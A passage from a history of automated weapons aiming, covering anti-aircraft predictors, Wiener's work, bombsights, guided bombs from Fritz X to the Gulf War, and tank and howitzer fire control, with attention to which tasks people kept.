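4. Power drives turn the guns towards that point and keep them moving with it.
5. The officer permits fire. The crews load, and go on loading as fast as they can.
6. Each fuze bursts its shell if it passes close enough.
7. The crews watch whether the bomb falls. If it flies on, they keep firing until it is out of range or over something they must not hit.

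Of the ten tasks in an attack, people still did the finding, identifying, deciding and assessing, with the radar's help, and they also loaded the guns. Machines did nearly all the locating, predicting, aiming and timing, although in the army's 1942 trial of the radar and the M-9 prototype, operators still matched a marker to the echo. The gun stood on the ground, so nobody had to hold it steady, and nothing steered the shell in flight.

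Automatic radar tracking left people with much less to do in the last minute, but their remaining decisions had larger consequences. In the 1930s, a wrong order had to pass through a dozen men, some of whom were looking at the aircraft and might notice the mistake. The men in the radar van saw only an echo on a screen, and once they had chosen it, the guns followed whatever had produced it.

### The flying bombs of 1944

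In June 1944 Germany began launching V-1s, pilotless jet aircraft carrying a warhead, at London. They flew at roughly 360 miles per hour and had a range of about 150 miles, according to a US Department of Defense history. At first anti-aircraft guns brought down only one in six, using an average of 2,500 shells for each one, according to The National Interest's *Cruise Missile Defense 101*. Other accounts put the share below one in ten.

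In mid-July Roderick Hill, who commanded Britain's air defences, moved nearly 1,000 guns from the hills of Kent to the coast. The guns received the new radars and proximity fuzes at about the same time. They shot down 17% of the bombs that entered their belt in the first week after the move, and 74% in the last week. Duncan Sandys, the politician in charge of countermeasures, gave these figures in a 1944 newspaper report kept by the archive Papers Past. He was announcing a success and may have exaggerated, but even a large exaggeration would leave a big improvement.

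The cause of the rise is harder to establish. The new position cannot be the whole explanation, because the rise came after the move. But equipment was still arriving and crews were learning to use it, and two percentages are not enough to show how much the radar, the predictor, the fuze and practice each contributed.

The V-1 was also close to an ideal target. It held one heading, speed and height, which matched the assumption built into the predictors, and it had no pilot to swerve when shells burst nearby. Its shape and behaviour made it easy to recognise. Hill's plan gave the guns and the fighters separate zones, so the gunners could treat almost anything that crossed their strip of coast as a V-1. People had done much of the identifying beforehand, when they set the zones and ordered their own pilots to stay out of the guns' strip.

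In the Pacific, the US Navy's tracking radars had trouble holding aircraft that came in low over the water, and Mindell notes that Japanese pilots took advantage of this. The 74% is therefore evidence of what automatic gunnery could do against a pilotless machine flying straight, but weak evidence of what it could do against piloted aircraft.

### Predicting the pilot

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, wanted to predict the paths of aircraft that did not fly straight. He worked with the engineer Julian Bigelow under a government contract from December 1940. Their first electrical network followed smooth curves well but oscillated violently when the curve had a corner. They then turned to statistics, because a pilot who weaves does not move entirely at random, and his recent movements give some information about his next ones.

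The principle shows up in a simplified version that uses a single measurement. Let x be the aircraft's present distance to one side of its average course, and σ the standard deviation of that distance. Let ρ be the correlation between the distance now and the distance h seconds later, which is close to 1 for a very short wait and falls towards 0 for a long one. If the prediction has to be a fixed multiple of x, the multiple with the smallest mean squared error is ρ, so

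best prediction = ρx, with a typical error of σ√(1 − ρ²)

If σ is 100 m and ρ is 0.95 after two seconds, the typical error is 31 m. If ρ falls to 0.2 after 20 seconds, the error is 98 m, hardly better than ignoring the weaving. Wiener's predictor used the whole recorded path, with a separate weight for each past moment, but its accuracy also declined as it predicted further ahead.

The machine's predictions depended on the pilot continuing to move in the same statistical pattern while the shell was in the air. *The Ontology of the Enemy*, a magazine interview (Najafi and Galison, 2003), explains that a rocking motion could come from the pilot, a gust or a badly designed wing, and that the mathematics treated all three alike. Data from one pilot did not predict another's movements very well, so the machine had to start again with every aircraft. If a pilot changed how he flew at the first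 shell burst, the record of his earlier movements would have been misleading.

Wiener and Bigelow demonstrated their predictor in July 1942. George Stibitz of Bell Laboratories, who supervised the project, said it gave him "the feeling of having my mind read". Warren Weaver, the head of the government's fire-control committee, wondered whether it was a useful miracle or a useless one. Shells took up to 20 seconds to arrive, but in the interview Galison says the predictor never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead.

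The theory also called for a very long record of the flight, while a battery might have only a few seconds of tracking before it needed a prediction. The device needed a lot of electronics. It also minimised the mean squared error, which was the wrong quantity. Suppose that one predictor misses by 5 m half the time and by 200 m the other half, while a second always misses by 50 m. The second has a much smaller mean squared error, but it never brings a shell within 10 m of the target, while the first does so half the time.

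Meanwhile the engineer Hendrik Bode and colleagues at Bell Laboratories were designing another predictor, the T-15. It calculated the target's average velocity from a stored early position, the current position and the time between them. On recorded flights, Wiener's method did only marginally better than Bode's much simpler one, and the committee ended Wiener's contract in January 1943. Wiener objected that it had compared the methods on only two flights. Two flights were too few to rank methods that close together, but only a clear advantage would have justified his machine's complexity, and nobody had found one. The army did not adopt the T-15 either. It was about twice as accurate as the M-9's prototype, but the M-9 was already in production.

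### Two histories of the episode

After the war Wiener turned this work into cybernetics, a general theory of control and communication in machines and animals. Historians disagree about how much of cybernetics began with him. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Galison, 1994) centres its account on how Wiener pictured his opponent. The gunner could not see or question the enemy pilot, so Wiener treated pilot and aircraft as one mechanism, known only by its movements. He then applied the same description to the Allied gunner, whose reaction time was one more delay in the system, and eventually to the human mind.

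Mindell argues that engineers had treated the human operator as part of the control system for years before Wiener put their practice into words. Sperry had described its operators as servomechanisms in 1930. In May 1941 Harold Hazen, an engineer on Weaver's committee, wrote that the committee should study the human being "as a servo", about a year before Wiener's first recorded mention of the operator as part of a feedback loop. Bell engineers analysed the gunner's eye, brain and muscles with the same diagrams they used for amplifiers. A British service manual, *Control Systems*, lists human operators next to amplifiers among the elements of a control system.

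These dates support Mindell on who came first. They are weaker evidence against Galison's main point, because Sperry and Hazen were describing their own side's operators. Applying that description to an enemy who was trying not to be predicted was a further step, which Wiener seems to have taken more seriously than anyone else in the programme.

Treating operators as components also raised the question of when they would fail. Weaver's committee paid psychologists to study how exercise, drugs, loud noises and electric shocks affected people working the controls. In one experiment, the psychologists tested five British sailors who had operated fire-control equipment, two of whom had broken down in combat off Crete. Without knowing which two, the psychologists tried psychiatric interviews, ink blots, eye examinations and electric shocks, but could not identify them.

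## Aerial bombing from the optical sight to the laser, 1940 to 1991

Bombers flew straight and level through anti-aircraft fire because their crews also had to predict where their bombs would land. A bomb keeps the forward speed of the aircraft that drops it, so the bombardier, the crew member who aims the bombs, has to release them well short of the target.

Without air resistance, a bomb dropped in level flight from height h falls for

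t = √(2h/g)

and travels forward by vt, where v is the aircraft's speed over the ground. From 7,000 m the fall takes about 38 seconds. At 80 metres per second the bomb covers about 3 km in that time, so the bombardier must release it when the target is still 3 km ahead, about 23 degrees forward of straight down.

At that height, small errors cause large misses. A bomb released one second late lands 80 m too far. Wind changes the aircraft's speed over the ground, so each metre per second of unnoticed wind moves the impact by about 38 m. An altimeter that reads 100 m too high adds another 22 m of error. If the sight's vertical reference is off by one degree, the line of sight meets the ground about 145 m from where it should.

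Real bombs also meet air resistance, which lengthens the fall and makes them lag behind the aircraft. Bombardiers called this lag "trail" and looked it up in tables for each type of bomb.

### The Norden sight

The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Bombing as a Technical Problem* lists three things the crew needed: a machine to do the calculation, a sight that stayed steady in turbulence, and a way for the bombardier to make small course changes without talking the pilot through them. The Americans met these needs by connecting the Norden bombsight to an autopilot. Carl Norden, a Dutch engineer, originally designed the sight for the US Navy, according to Air University's *Once Top Secret WWII Bombsights See Light of Day*.

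A bomb run went like this:

1. The bombardier set the altitude, the airspeed and the trail. Glenn's Museum, a website on old computing devices, shows the knobs for these and several other settings.
2. He looked through a telescope that a gyroscope kept steady and turned the whole sight until its vertical line passed through the target. Then he engaged a clutch to the autopilot, which, as the San Diego Air and Space Museum's *Norden Bombsight* describes, steered the aircraft to follow the sight.
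3. A motor swung the telescope downwards as the target came closer. If the crosshairs crept off the target, the speed set in the machine was wrong, and the bombardier turned a knob until they stayed put. This corrected for wind along the course without anyone having to measure it.
4. The sight kept comparing the telescope's angle with the angle at which the bombs had to go. When the two matched, it released them.

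During the last part of the bombing run, the bombardier steered the aircraft through the bombsight, which also determined when to release the bombs. He still had to recognise the target and watch for the crosshairs drifting off it. The sight could not detect this drift, so he had to correct it by hand.

### Test ranges and combat

Student bombardiers had to keep their average error within 230 feet (70 m) from 12,000 feet, and those who moved on to combat training had hit their targets 22% of the time, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Bombing as a Manpower Problem*. Public claims for the Norden bombsight were stronger than the training standard. Newspapers claimed that it could put a bomb in a pickle barrel, and a web page called *Norden Bombsight* repeats a more modest claim, that it could put one in a circle 100 feet (30 m) across.

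*AWPD 42 Tab C*, part of the American air plan of 1942, assumed a larger average error of 1,000 feet (305 m). It calculated how many bombs would give a 90% chance of enough hits, and noted that the hundreds that missed would do a "tremendous amount of incidental damage". The planners had therefore accepted this inaccuracy before the main campaign began.

Bombing over Germany was even less accurate. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), whose staff inspected several hundred German plants and cities, found that only about 20% of bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. The share was highest in February 1945, at 70%. If the misses followed a bell curve, the CEP would be about 540 m for the whole war and 230 m for that month.

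Air & Space Forces Magazine gives an average error of 1,200 feet for 1943 and says this meant that 16% of bombs fell within 1,000 feet. The two numbers don't fit together very well, because with a bell curve, an average error of 1,200 feet would put about 42% of bombs within that distance. Perhaps the average leaves out bombs that fell so far away that nobody plotted them. The 16% is closer to the Survey's result and is probably the better guide.

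The Survey attributes the gap in accuracy between the test range and combat to cloud, haze, smoke screens, hurried training, enemy fighters that forced the bombers into tight formations, and anti-aircraft guns that forced them to keep the bombing run short. The sight's calculations explain little of the gap. A bombardier who cannot see the target through cloud cannot tell whether his crosshairs are drifting off it.

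The Royal Air Force gave up daylight attacks on industry in 1940 because its losses were too heavy. It then tried to hit oil, aluminium and aircraft plants at night, but could not find them often enough, so it chose to attack cities instead. The Survey estimates that Allied bombing killed some 300,000 German civilians.

### Dropping on the leader's signal

Bombers in a tight formation could not each follow their own sight, because they would have collided. From 1943 American groups increasingly put their best bombardier in the lead aircraft, and the other crews dropped when they saw his bombs fall. Some of the following bombers carried no trained bombardier, so a gunner known as a "togglier" flipped the release switch. The Army Air Forces trained more than 45,000 bombardiers, but many of those who flew in the following aircraft did not aim their bombs.

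This resembled Percy Scott's director, which had let one man aim and fire for a whole battleship, and it had the same advantage that a very good bombardier could aim for everyone. But the bombs fell in a pattern about as wide as the formation, instead of converging on one point like a ship's shells. According to WW2 Weapons' *Bombing accuracy*, an undated web page, formations three aircraft wide were 45% more accurate than formations nine wide. Each togglier's reaction time added to the error, since a bomber flying at 80 metres per second travels 40 metres in half a second.

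If the leader aimed at the wrong target, the rest of the formation bombed it too. On 1 April 1944, American crews who had strayed off course in bad weather bombed the Swiss town of Schaffhausen and killed about 40 people.

Radar let crews bomb through cloud, which covered much of Germany for much of the year. An antenna under the aircraft swept the ground with pulses. Water reflected them away and stayed dark on the operator's screen, while buildings returned strong echoes. The operator called out angles to the target, and the bombardier used them to set the sight instead of measuring by eye. Ports and river bends showed up well, but a particular factory usually did not, so a crew could often identify the city below without being able to pick out the target in it.

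### The first bombs that could turn

Where an unguided bomb lands depends on the aircraft's speed and direction at release, the bomb's shape and the wind (Air Force Magazine, 2010). During the Second World War, engineers began to build weapons whose course could be corrected on the way down, either automatically or by a person.

Fritz X was a German armour-piercing bomb of about 1,400 kg with a flare in its tail. The bombardier used a small joystick to move control surfaces on the tail by radio, keeping the flare lined up with the ship below. On 9 September 1943, Fritz X bombs sank the Italian battleship Roma, killing more than 1,200 men. The bomber was an easy target because it had to slow down and hold a steady course so that the bombardier could keep both flare and ship in view. The Allies also learned to jam the radio link.

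The American Azon was a simpler weapon, a 1,000-pound bomb that the bombardier could steer left and right but not make fly farther or shorter. It suited railways and bridges, because if the aircraft flew along the line of the track, a bomb that fell long or short could still hit. Crews used it against railway bridges in Burma from late 1944.

A person steered both bombs throughout their fall, but the Mk-24, an American torpedo first used in 1943, steered itself after release. An aircraft dropped it where a submarine had just dived, and it circled until it picked up a sound. It had four underwater microphones around its body, which partly blocked sound from the far side, so a noise to the left was louder in the left microphone. The torpedo turned towards the louder side until the signals were equal, and a second pair of microphones steered it up and down in the same way. It sank its first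 submarines in May of that year.

The Mk-24's target profile, meaning the sensor pattern it treated as a target, was any underwater noise that was loud enough. It could not have told a German submarine from a British one, but the aircrew had usually seen and identified the submarine themselves a minute or so earlier. The torpedo was slow and its battery lasted only minutes, so little else was likely to be within reach. Safety therefore depended on where and when the aircrew dropped it.

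### The bridge at Thanh Hoa

Twenty years later, most American aircraft still dropped unguided bombs. The best-known example of the consequences was the railway and road bridge at Thanh Hoa in North Vietnam, which the Vietnamese called the Dragon's Jaw. It measured 540 by 56 feet (165 by 17 m), according to Frantiska, writing for the Warfare History Network.

On the first raid, in April 1965, pilots fired Bullpup missiles, which they steered by radio with a joystick, much as German crews had steered Fritz X. One pilot said the missiles, which had 250-pound warheads, "bounced off" the target. The next day 46 aircraft dropped about 300 bombs, with no better result. By 1972 the Air Force and Navy had flown 871 sorties and lost 11 aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. *Smart Bombs Wrecking Red Supply Routes* (1972), an Associated Press report in Pacific Stars and Stripes, counts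 more than 1,000 aircraft sent and 30 lost.

The article *Thanh Hoa* quotes General John Vogt, who helped plan the campaign, as saying that unguided bombs had a CEP of 250 to 350 feet in combat. If the CEP is 300 feet and bombs scatter equally in every direction, a bomb aimed at the centre of the bridge has about a 6% chance of hitting it, so 300 bombs should score nearly 20 hits on average. Yet the bridge stood, which suggests that the bombs also had to be heavy enough and hit the right part of the structure.

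Joseph Davis, a colonel at an Air Force test centre in Florida, and Weldon Word, an engineer at the company Texas Instruments, adapted the US Army's laser guidance to bombs. The Air Force first tried the result in combat in 1968, as the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Getting Closer* recounts. An attack with such a bomb works as follows:

1. A crew member finds the target through a telescope or camera and points a laser, the designator, at it. The beam is invisible and makes a small spot on the target.
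2. The laser flashes at a set rate, which serves as a code. The bomb responds only to its own code, so that it doesn't follow a spot meant for another bomb.
3. The aircraft releases the bomb close enough to the right place that it can still glide to the spot. It has no engine, so it cannot make up for a bad release.
4. In the bomb's nose, the seeker focuses the reflected light onto a detector divided into four quarters. If the spot is off to one side, one half receives more light than the other.
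5. A small computer compares the quarters and moves fins to turn the bomb until the light is even again. It repeats this until impact.

The fins on the earlier bombs made jerky corrections. According to the website Air Power Australia, the Paveway III, first used in combat in 1991, moved its fins only as far as needed and had an autopilot for the middle of its flight.

One crew can mark the target with a laser while crews in other aircraft drop the bombs, so only the marking crew has to recognise the target. But someone has to keep the laser spot on the target until the bomb arrives. If cloud or smoke blocks the beam, or the marking aircraft swerves, the bomb loses its guidance. A Marine Corps document that the Defense Department published through GulfLINK (1996) calls air superiority "a given requirement" for these weapons because the marking aircraft has to fly steadily.

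Laser-guided bombs brought down the Thanh Hoa bridge in 1972, though accounts differ on the date. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *27 Apr 1972* credits a raid that day by twelve Phantom fighters, eight of them carrying laser-guided bombs. The Associated Press report of 1 June gives the date as 12 May and says 16 aircraft took part, with none lost. The Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of April 7*, an official history page, also places the raid in May and says the aircraft used television-guided bombs as well. May seems more likely, since a report written within three weeks is unlikely to have the month wrong.

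The comparison with 1965 doesn't isolate the effect of guidance, because the new bombs weighed 2,000 or 3,000 pounds and many of the old ones weighed 750. Still, a few dozen heavy unguided bombs could not have been expected to do the same job. The Air Force museum's figures for all of Southeast Asia are stronger evidence than the attacks on one bridge. Almost half of all laser-guided bombs hit their target, and most of the rest fell within 25 feet (8 m) of it.

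Compared with a bomber of 1944, the laser bomb moved the work around as follows.

| Task | Lead bomber with a Norden sight, 1944 | Aircraft with a laser-guided bomb, 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Find and identify | Staff beforehand, then the bombardier through a telescope | Staff beforehand, then the pilot or weapons officer on a display |
| Decide to attack | Commanders, before take-off | Usually commanders, before take-off |
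| Locate and predict | Sight, with the bombardier correcting it | Aircraft's computer |
| Aim | Bombardier with the crosshairs, autopilot with the aircraft | Pilot or weapons officer with the laser spot |
| Hold steady | Gyroscope in the sight | Stabilised mount of the laser |
| Time the release | Sight | Aircraft's computer, with the pilot's consent |
| Steer in flight | Nobody | Seeker and fins |
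| Assess | Photographs | Cockpit video and photographs |

A bombardier in 1944 had finished aiming when the bombs left the aircraft. With a laser-guided bomb, someone had to keep a laser spot on the target while the bomb fell. Automating the steering therefore kept a person watching the target for longer, which gave them a chance to notice a mistake and move the spot away.

### What guided bombs did in 1991

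American aircraft dropped 9,342 guided and 210,004 unguided bombs in the Gulf War of 1991, so only about 4% were guided, although television made it look like a war of laser-guided bombs. The bomb counts come from the Gulf War Air Power Survey, which the US Air Force commissioned after the war. *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reprints them. By weight, guided weapons made up 8.4% of what the coalition dropped, according to Air Power Australia's *Desert Storm An Analytical Perspective*, which attributes the low share to a shortage of laser pods. An average laser-guided bomb cost about 48 times as much as an ordinary one.

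The Defense Department reported that the F-117, the stealth aircraft that attacked many of the best-defended targets, hit with 80% of its bombs. GAO checked the 1,677 hits in the database of the 37th Tactical Fighter Wing, the unit that flew the F-117s, and found that about a third lacked supporting video or conflicted with other entries. Some bombs recorded as hits had landed on the wrong bunker, and one was up to 164.5 m from the aiming point. In peacetime training, the same unit had called any miss of more than 3 feet (0.9 m) a gross error. GAO estimated that the true hit rate was between 55 and 80%.

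The F-117 dropped no bombs on a quarter of its planned strikes, mostly because of the weather. Counting those strikes, GAO estimated that a planned strike had a 41 to 60% chance of hitting its target. The Defense Department replied that even if only "two out of every five bombs delivered were on target", that was a huge advance. This reply understated the bombs' accuracy, because the 41% includes strikes on which the pilot dropped none.

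GAO also tested a manufacturer's slogan, "one target, one bomb". Crews dropped at least two laser-guided bombs on each of 20 sampled aiming points, and four on average. This is weak evidence that the guidance was inaccurate, because many of the targets were hardened bunkers and bridges that could survive a direct hit. Some of the extra bombs were dropped because of failures in the last of the ten tasks, assessing the result. At Tallil airfield, at least seven bombs hit one bunker, although video showed that the third and fourth had done the required damage. The people ordering the next strike had either not received or not understood that information.

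Defenders of the new weapons criticised the audit. Frederick Frostic, a Pentagon official, called it simplistic in The Spokesman-Review because guided weapons had been used against the toughest defences and older ones had not. *GAO Launches a Dud*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, attacked it for implying that expensive weapons were no better than cheap ones. On accuracy they have a good case. The F-117 bombs that the wing counted as misses landed 69 m from the target on average, where it recorded the distance, while in the Second World War four bombs in five fell more than 305 m away. But GAO was right that greater accuracy did not translate neatly into destroyed targets. Navy aircraft used about 11 laser-guided bombs for each bridge span they brought down, compared with 85 unguided ones, but the guided bombs cost three to four times as much per span. Those figures are weak evidence because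 they cover only four spans.

Greater accuracy also did little to help pilots recognise targets. To avoid guns and small missiles, most aircraft bombed from medium or high altitude, where their sensors showed less detail. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm Air War* reports that pilots said they sometimes could not tell a tank from a truck, or whether the vehicle had already been destroyed.

### The Amiriyah shelter

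Before dawn on 13 February 1991, F-117s dropped two laser-guided bombs on a concrete shelter in the Amiriyah district of Baghdad. The bombs went through the roof and killed more than 400 civilians, many of them children.

The guidance worked correctly. American planners had listed the building as a military command bunker, citing radio signals, a camouflaged roof and a fence around the site. Iraq had built it as an air-raid shelter during its war with Iran, and families from the neighbourhood were sleeping there at night. American officials said they had not known the families were there. Human Rights Watch argued that the officials had known of the building's earlier use as a shelter and should have given a warning before treating it as a military target.

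The pilots had correctly identified the building in their orders. A pilot holding a laser spot on a concrete roof can check the roof's shape and position against a photograph, but he cannot see who is underneath. Staff had judged what the building was for days earlier, from other evidence. Having a person watch the target until impact gave no protection against an error in that judgement, and an unguided bomb might well have missed the shelter.

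Afterwards senior commanders reviewed proposed targets in Baghdad themselves, and aircraft struck few of them in the last two weeks of the war.

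## Stabilised tank guns and self-aiming howitzers, 1941 to today

A tank driving across a field pitches faster and less regularly than a warship rolls, so its gunner can't wait for the motion to bring the sights back onto the target. Early in the Second World War a crew could stop to fire, which made the tank easier to hit, or fire on the move and usually miss. Engineers built the gun stabiliser so that crews could fire accurately without stopping.

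It is a closed loop with four steps:

1. A gyroscope, which warships already used as a reference for their roll, senses that the barrel has turned away from its line.
2. A sensor on the gyroscope produces a signal that grows with the error.
3. An amplifier strengthens the signal and drives a hydraulic or electric motor.
4. The motor turns the gun back. As the error shrinks, so does the push.

To aim, the gunner shifts the line that the gyroscope holds, and the motor brings the gun after it.

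In the simplest version, the motor turns the gun K degrees against the hull's movement for every degree of error that remains. Then

remaining error = hull movement / (1 + K)

If K is 50 and the hull pitches by 5 degrees, the gun ends up about 0.1 degrees off, or 1.7 m at a range of 1,000 m. A larger K reduces the error, but a heavy gun responds late, and a motor that pushes hard on an outdated signal swings the gun past its line and back again. A larger K also requires more power than a tank can easily spare.

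### The stabiliser that many crews left off

From November 1941, American factories fitted stabilisers to most of their tanks. The stabilisers corrected only the gun's elevation, so the gunner still had to correct its direction himself.

World of Tanks' *The Chieftain's Hatch*, a history column on a video game's website, reprints an April 1944 draft report by the US Armored Board, which tested equipment for the tank forces. According to the report, the army kept the stabiliser secret at first, so few crews learned to use or maintain it. When crews tried it, it usually didn't work, and all but a few units gave it up. Older models leaked oil even when new. Until early 1943 the Armored School taught students how the device worked but not how to shoot with it. The army's gunnery manuals were also late. Cameron (2025), in *U.S Tank Gunnery*, writes that the first came out in April 1943 and did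 not reach units until the following winter.

Some units did well with the stabiliser. The 3rd Armored Division made a sliding weight that balanced the gun when the stabiliser was on, and the 753rd Tank Battalion reported great success against enemy tanks in Italy. The column concludes that the training was at fault, not the stabiliser.

Firing trials suggest that this overrates the device. *Tank Fire Control Systems Study* (Brown, 1955), a report for an American arsenal, reprints results from a 1944 test at 500 yards (457 m). They are given in mils, a unit of angle. One mil spans about 1 m at a range of 1,000 m.

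| How the tank fired | Sideways spread (standard deviation) | Vertical spread (standard deviation) | Chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stopping | 0.75 mil | 0.90 mil | 99% |
| Moving, stabiliser on | 2.86 mil | 2.20 mil | 46% |
| Moving, stabiliser off | 2.80 mil | 6.00 mil | 20% |

The last column can be calculated from the two before it if the shots scatter in a bell curve around the centre of a target 7.5 feet (2.3 m) square. The stabiliser cut the vertical spread by almost two thirds and, as expected, did not reduce the sideways spread. It roughly doubled the chance of a hit, but stopping the tank doubled it again. The Armored Board expected about 50% hits on the front of a tank at this range, but it was working with the laboratory that ran the trials, so its estimate is not independent support.

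According to Brown, a crew driving at 15 mph needed 14 to 18 seconds to halt, engage the target and fire, while a crew firing on the move at 500 yards needed 8 to 10 seconds. Firing on the move therefore made sense if the enemy was likely to shoot within those few seconds. After the first shot, a halted tank had the advantage because it could fire every 7 seconds, about twice as fast as a moving one.

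The same laboratory tested the machine gun mounted beside the main gun. In the Armored Medical Research Laboratory's *Determination of the Sources, Magnitude and Costs of Gunnery Errors* (1944), a tank moving at 10 mph put 226 of 500 rounds on a 12-foot (3.7 m) square panel at 500 yards with the stabiliser, and 88 of 500 without it. The stabiliser gave no clear advantage at walking pace against the silhouette of a man lying down. The ground was smooth and the crew knew the ranges, so combat results would have been worse. The laboratory recommended that any new stabiliser also steady the gun from side to side.

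Crews shot much better with the stabiliser off if they could stop to fire, so those who left it off may have done so for that reason rather than out of ignorance.

### Holding the gun in both directions

Britain's Centurion tank had a stabiliser for the turret as well as the gun. In a 1948 test, three gunners tracked a target from a moving Centurion and from an American M4, whose stabiliser worked only in elevation. On a zigzag course at 6 mph, the M4's gun wandered sideways with a standard deviation of 19 to 27 mils, while the Centurion's stayed near 2. At 1,000 m, those deviations are about 19 to 27 m for the M4 and 2 m for the Centurion.

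Once the gun was steadier, the crew's own movement mattered more. Another instalment of World of Tanks' *The Chieftain's Hatch* reprints the US Army's observations on firing from a moving Centurion II. The gunner clung to the controls to stay upright, which disturbed the aim. The commander couldn't use binoculars. The gun kept its angle to the horizon while the floor pitched, so the breech seemed to leap up and down as the loader tried to push a shell into it. Blast and dust could blind the driver for up to 20 seconds.

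Designers later steadied the crew as well as the gun. The gunner of an American Abrams sits wedged between a backrest and a chest rest, and British designers bolted the gunner's handles in place so that he can hold on to them while steering the turret with his thumb. On the German Leopard 2, the gun moves to a fixed position after each shot so that the loader doesn't have to follow its movement.

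Not every army considered gun stabilisers worthwhile. France began producing its AMX-30 in 1966, and the CIA's *Worldwide Tank Fire-Control Systems* (1983) states that the tank could not fire on the move. The French manufacturer had tested a stabilised version, but nobody adopted it. Brown had also doubted, in a footnote, whether anyone had properly studied the need for stabilisers in tanks.

### A trigger that gives permission

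A more powerful motor could not solve another problem, the half-second delay between the gunner's decision to fire and the shot. Most of the delay was human reaction time, and the rest was in the firing mechanism. After that half-second, a moving gun's position had no measurable connection with its position when the gunner decided, so he was in effect firing at a random moment, however carefully he timed the shot.

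Brown evaluated a remedy with three switches. The gunner closes the first when he wants to fire. The second closes automatically when the gun is near enough to the line of sight in direction, and the third when it is near enough in elevation. The gun fires only when all three are closed. German tanks in the Second World War and Russian-built tanks in Korea had used devices of this kind.

With such a circuit, the gun can wobble more. The sight is light, so a small motor can hold it steady while the heavy gun follows loosely and fires as it swings through the right line. For a 75 mm gun at 700 yards (640 m), Brown calculated a 46% chance of a hit with gun and sight stabilised together. A tightly stabilised sight, an almost unstabilised gun and a firing window of one mil to each side raised the chance to 60%. Without the window, the same gun and sight would have hit about 2% of the time. These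 figures are calculations rather than firing results, and Brown calls the conclusions tentative.

The gunner pays for the accuracy by waiting. If the gun's error has a standard deviation σ in each direction and the window extends A to each side, the chance that the gun is inside it at a given moment is

P = (2Φ(A/σ) − 1)²

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a window of one mil, P is 47% if σ is one mil but only 7% if σ is three. Brown expected the circuit to add 2 to 4 seconds on average to each shot after the first.

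When the gunner pulls the trigger, he permits the gun to fire, and the circuit determines the exact moment. He still chooses the target and decides whether to shoot. The circuit can hold back a shot he has ordered, but it can't fire the gun unless he pulls the trigger.

### A shot from a modern tank

Neither a steady gun nor a well-timed shot corrects a wrong range. A shell falls by ½gt² in its flight time t, so if the gunner overestimates the range by a fraction p, the shell passes the target too high by about

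error = ½gt²p

At an average speed of 600 metres per second, a shell takes 1.5 seconds to travel 900 m and drops 11 m on the way. Brown put the average error of a range judged by eye at 17 to 20%. Overestimating this range by 17% sends the shell 1.9 m too high, over the top of most tanks if the gunner aimed at the middle. An optical rangefinder was more accurate but took 5 to 15 seconds to use on the move, longer than the time a stabiliser saved. A laser rangefinder measures the distance almost instantly by timing a light pulse to the target and back. If its reading is 5 m out, the shell lands about 6 cm from the point of aim.

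A shot from a tank with a laser and a computer goes like this:

1. The commander searches through a stabilised sight that turns all the way round. On finding a target he can make the gunner's sight turn to the same spot, as Electronics For You's *Fire Control Systems* describes.
2. The gunner identifies the target, puts the crosshairs on it and fires the laser. The Leopard 1A5 in Ukrainian service works this way, according to *Ukraine’s Leopard 1A5 Tanks Are Excellent Shooters*.
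3. The gunner keeps the crosshairs on the target. The computer measures how fast the sight is turning and works out the lead, which is 13 m if the target crosses at 10 metres per second and the shell takes 1.3 seconds.
4. The computer corrects for the wind, the wear of the barrel, its slight droop and the temperature of the propellant.
5. Motors turn the gun to the computed line, while the sight stays on the target.
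6. The commander orders fire and the gunner pulls the trigger. In India's Arjun tank, DefenceTalk explains, the gun fires only once it reaches the position that the computer has set.

Like an anti-aircraft predictor, the computer treats the target's course and speed as constant, which is a safer assumption here because a tank can't turn far in 1.3 seconds.

Some newer tanks, such as Israel's Merkava Mark 4, can also do the tracking in the third step. The gunner marks an object in the picture, and software compares each new image with the last and turns the sight to follow the object. The gunner still has to watch, because smoke or a second vehicle crossing in front can make the software follow the wrong one.

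Few hit rates for these systems are public. KNDS, which makes the Leopard 2A8, advertises a high chance of hitting with the first round, moving or stationary, but gives no number. There is better evidence of what crews still get wrong. Cameron reports that crews at a recent US Army tank gunnery competition struggled to find and identify targets. They even struggled to align their sights with their guns, and the computer can't correct for a misaligned sight.

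### Howitzers that lay themselves

A howitzer crew firing indirectly needs to know the gun's position and heading, which in the First World War took surveyors and an aiming point. In the 1970s, makers began to equip the vehicle with inertial navigation. This system calculates the vehicle's position from measured accelerations and rotations, without outside signals. France's GCT-155, fielded in 1977, combined inertial navigation with automatic loading and needed a crew of four, according to Armada International's *Digital Gunfire* (2017).

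The Swedish-designed Archer, a gun mounted on a truck, automates more of the work. Its navigation system tracks its position as it drives. An observer measures the distance to the target with a laser and the direction with a digital compass, and a terminal converts these into coordinates and sends them by radio. The gun's computer calculates direction, elevation and propellant charge, motors aim the barrel, and a machine loads it. The crew of four can fire the first shot within 30 seconds of stopping. A towed gun such as the American M777 normally has a crew of about eight, who need a few minutes to unhitch, anchor and aim it. Those minutes matter because enemy radar can trace shells back to the gun that fired them.

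Fast automatic laying also lets one gun land several shells at once. Without air resistance, a shell travels the same distance at any two elevations that add up to 90 degrees. At 600 metres per second, it can reach a target 20 km away at an elevation of 16.5 or 73.5 degrees, with flight times of about 35 and 117 seconds. If the gun fires the high shell first and the low one 82 seconds later, both land together. By also varying the propellant charge, Archer can do this with up to six shells.

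The army has since given the M777 its own navigation system and computer, though the crew still turn the barrel by hand. The crew can now take a mission directly from an observer instead of through the battery's fire direction centre, where staff used to do the calculations. Armada International welcomes this as reuniting the observer and the gun. Skipping the centre saves time, but it also removes staff who might have noticed that the coordinates lay in a village. Commanders can still follow the mission on the network, but they would have to check it before the gun fires to catch such a mistake.

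Errors in the observer's measurements now limit accuracy more than errors in laying the gun. If the observer's compass is half a degree out, a target 5 km away appears 44 m from its true position. Satellite guidance in the shell doesn't correct this error either.

| Task | Tank stopping to fire, 1944 | Modern tank on the move | Self-laying howitzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and identify | Commander and gunner | Commander and gunner, with stabilised sights | Observer or staff |
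| Decide to attack | Commander | Commander | Commanders or fire-control staff |
| Locate | Commander or gunner, by eye | Laser | Observer's laser and compass, gun's navigation system |
| Predict | Gunner | Computer | Computer, if the target moves at all |
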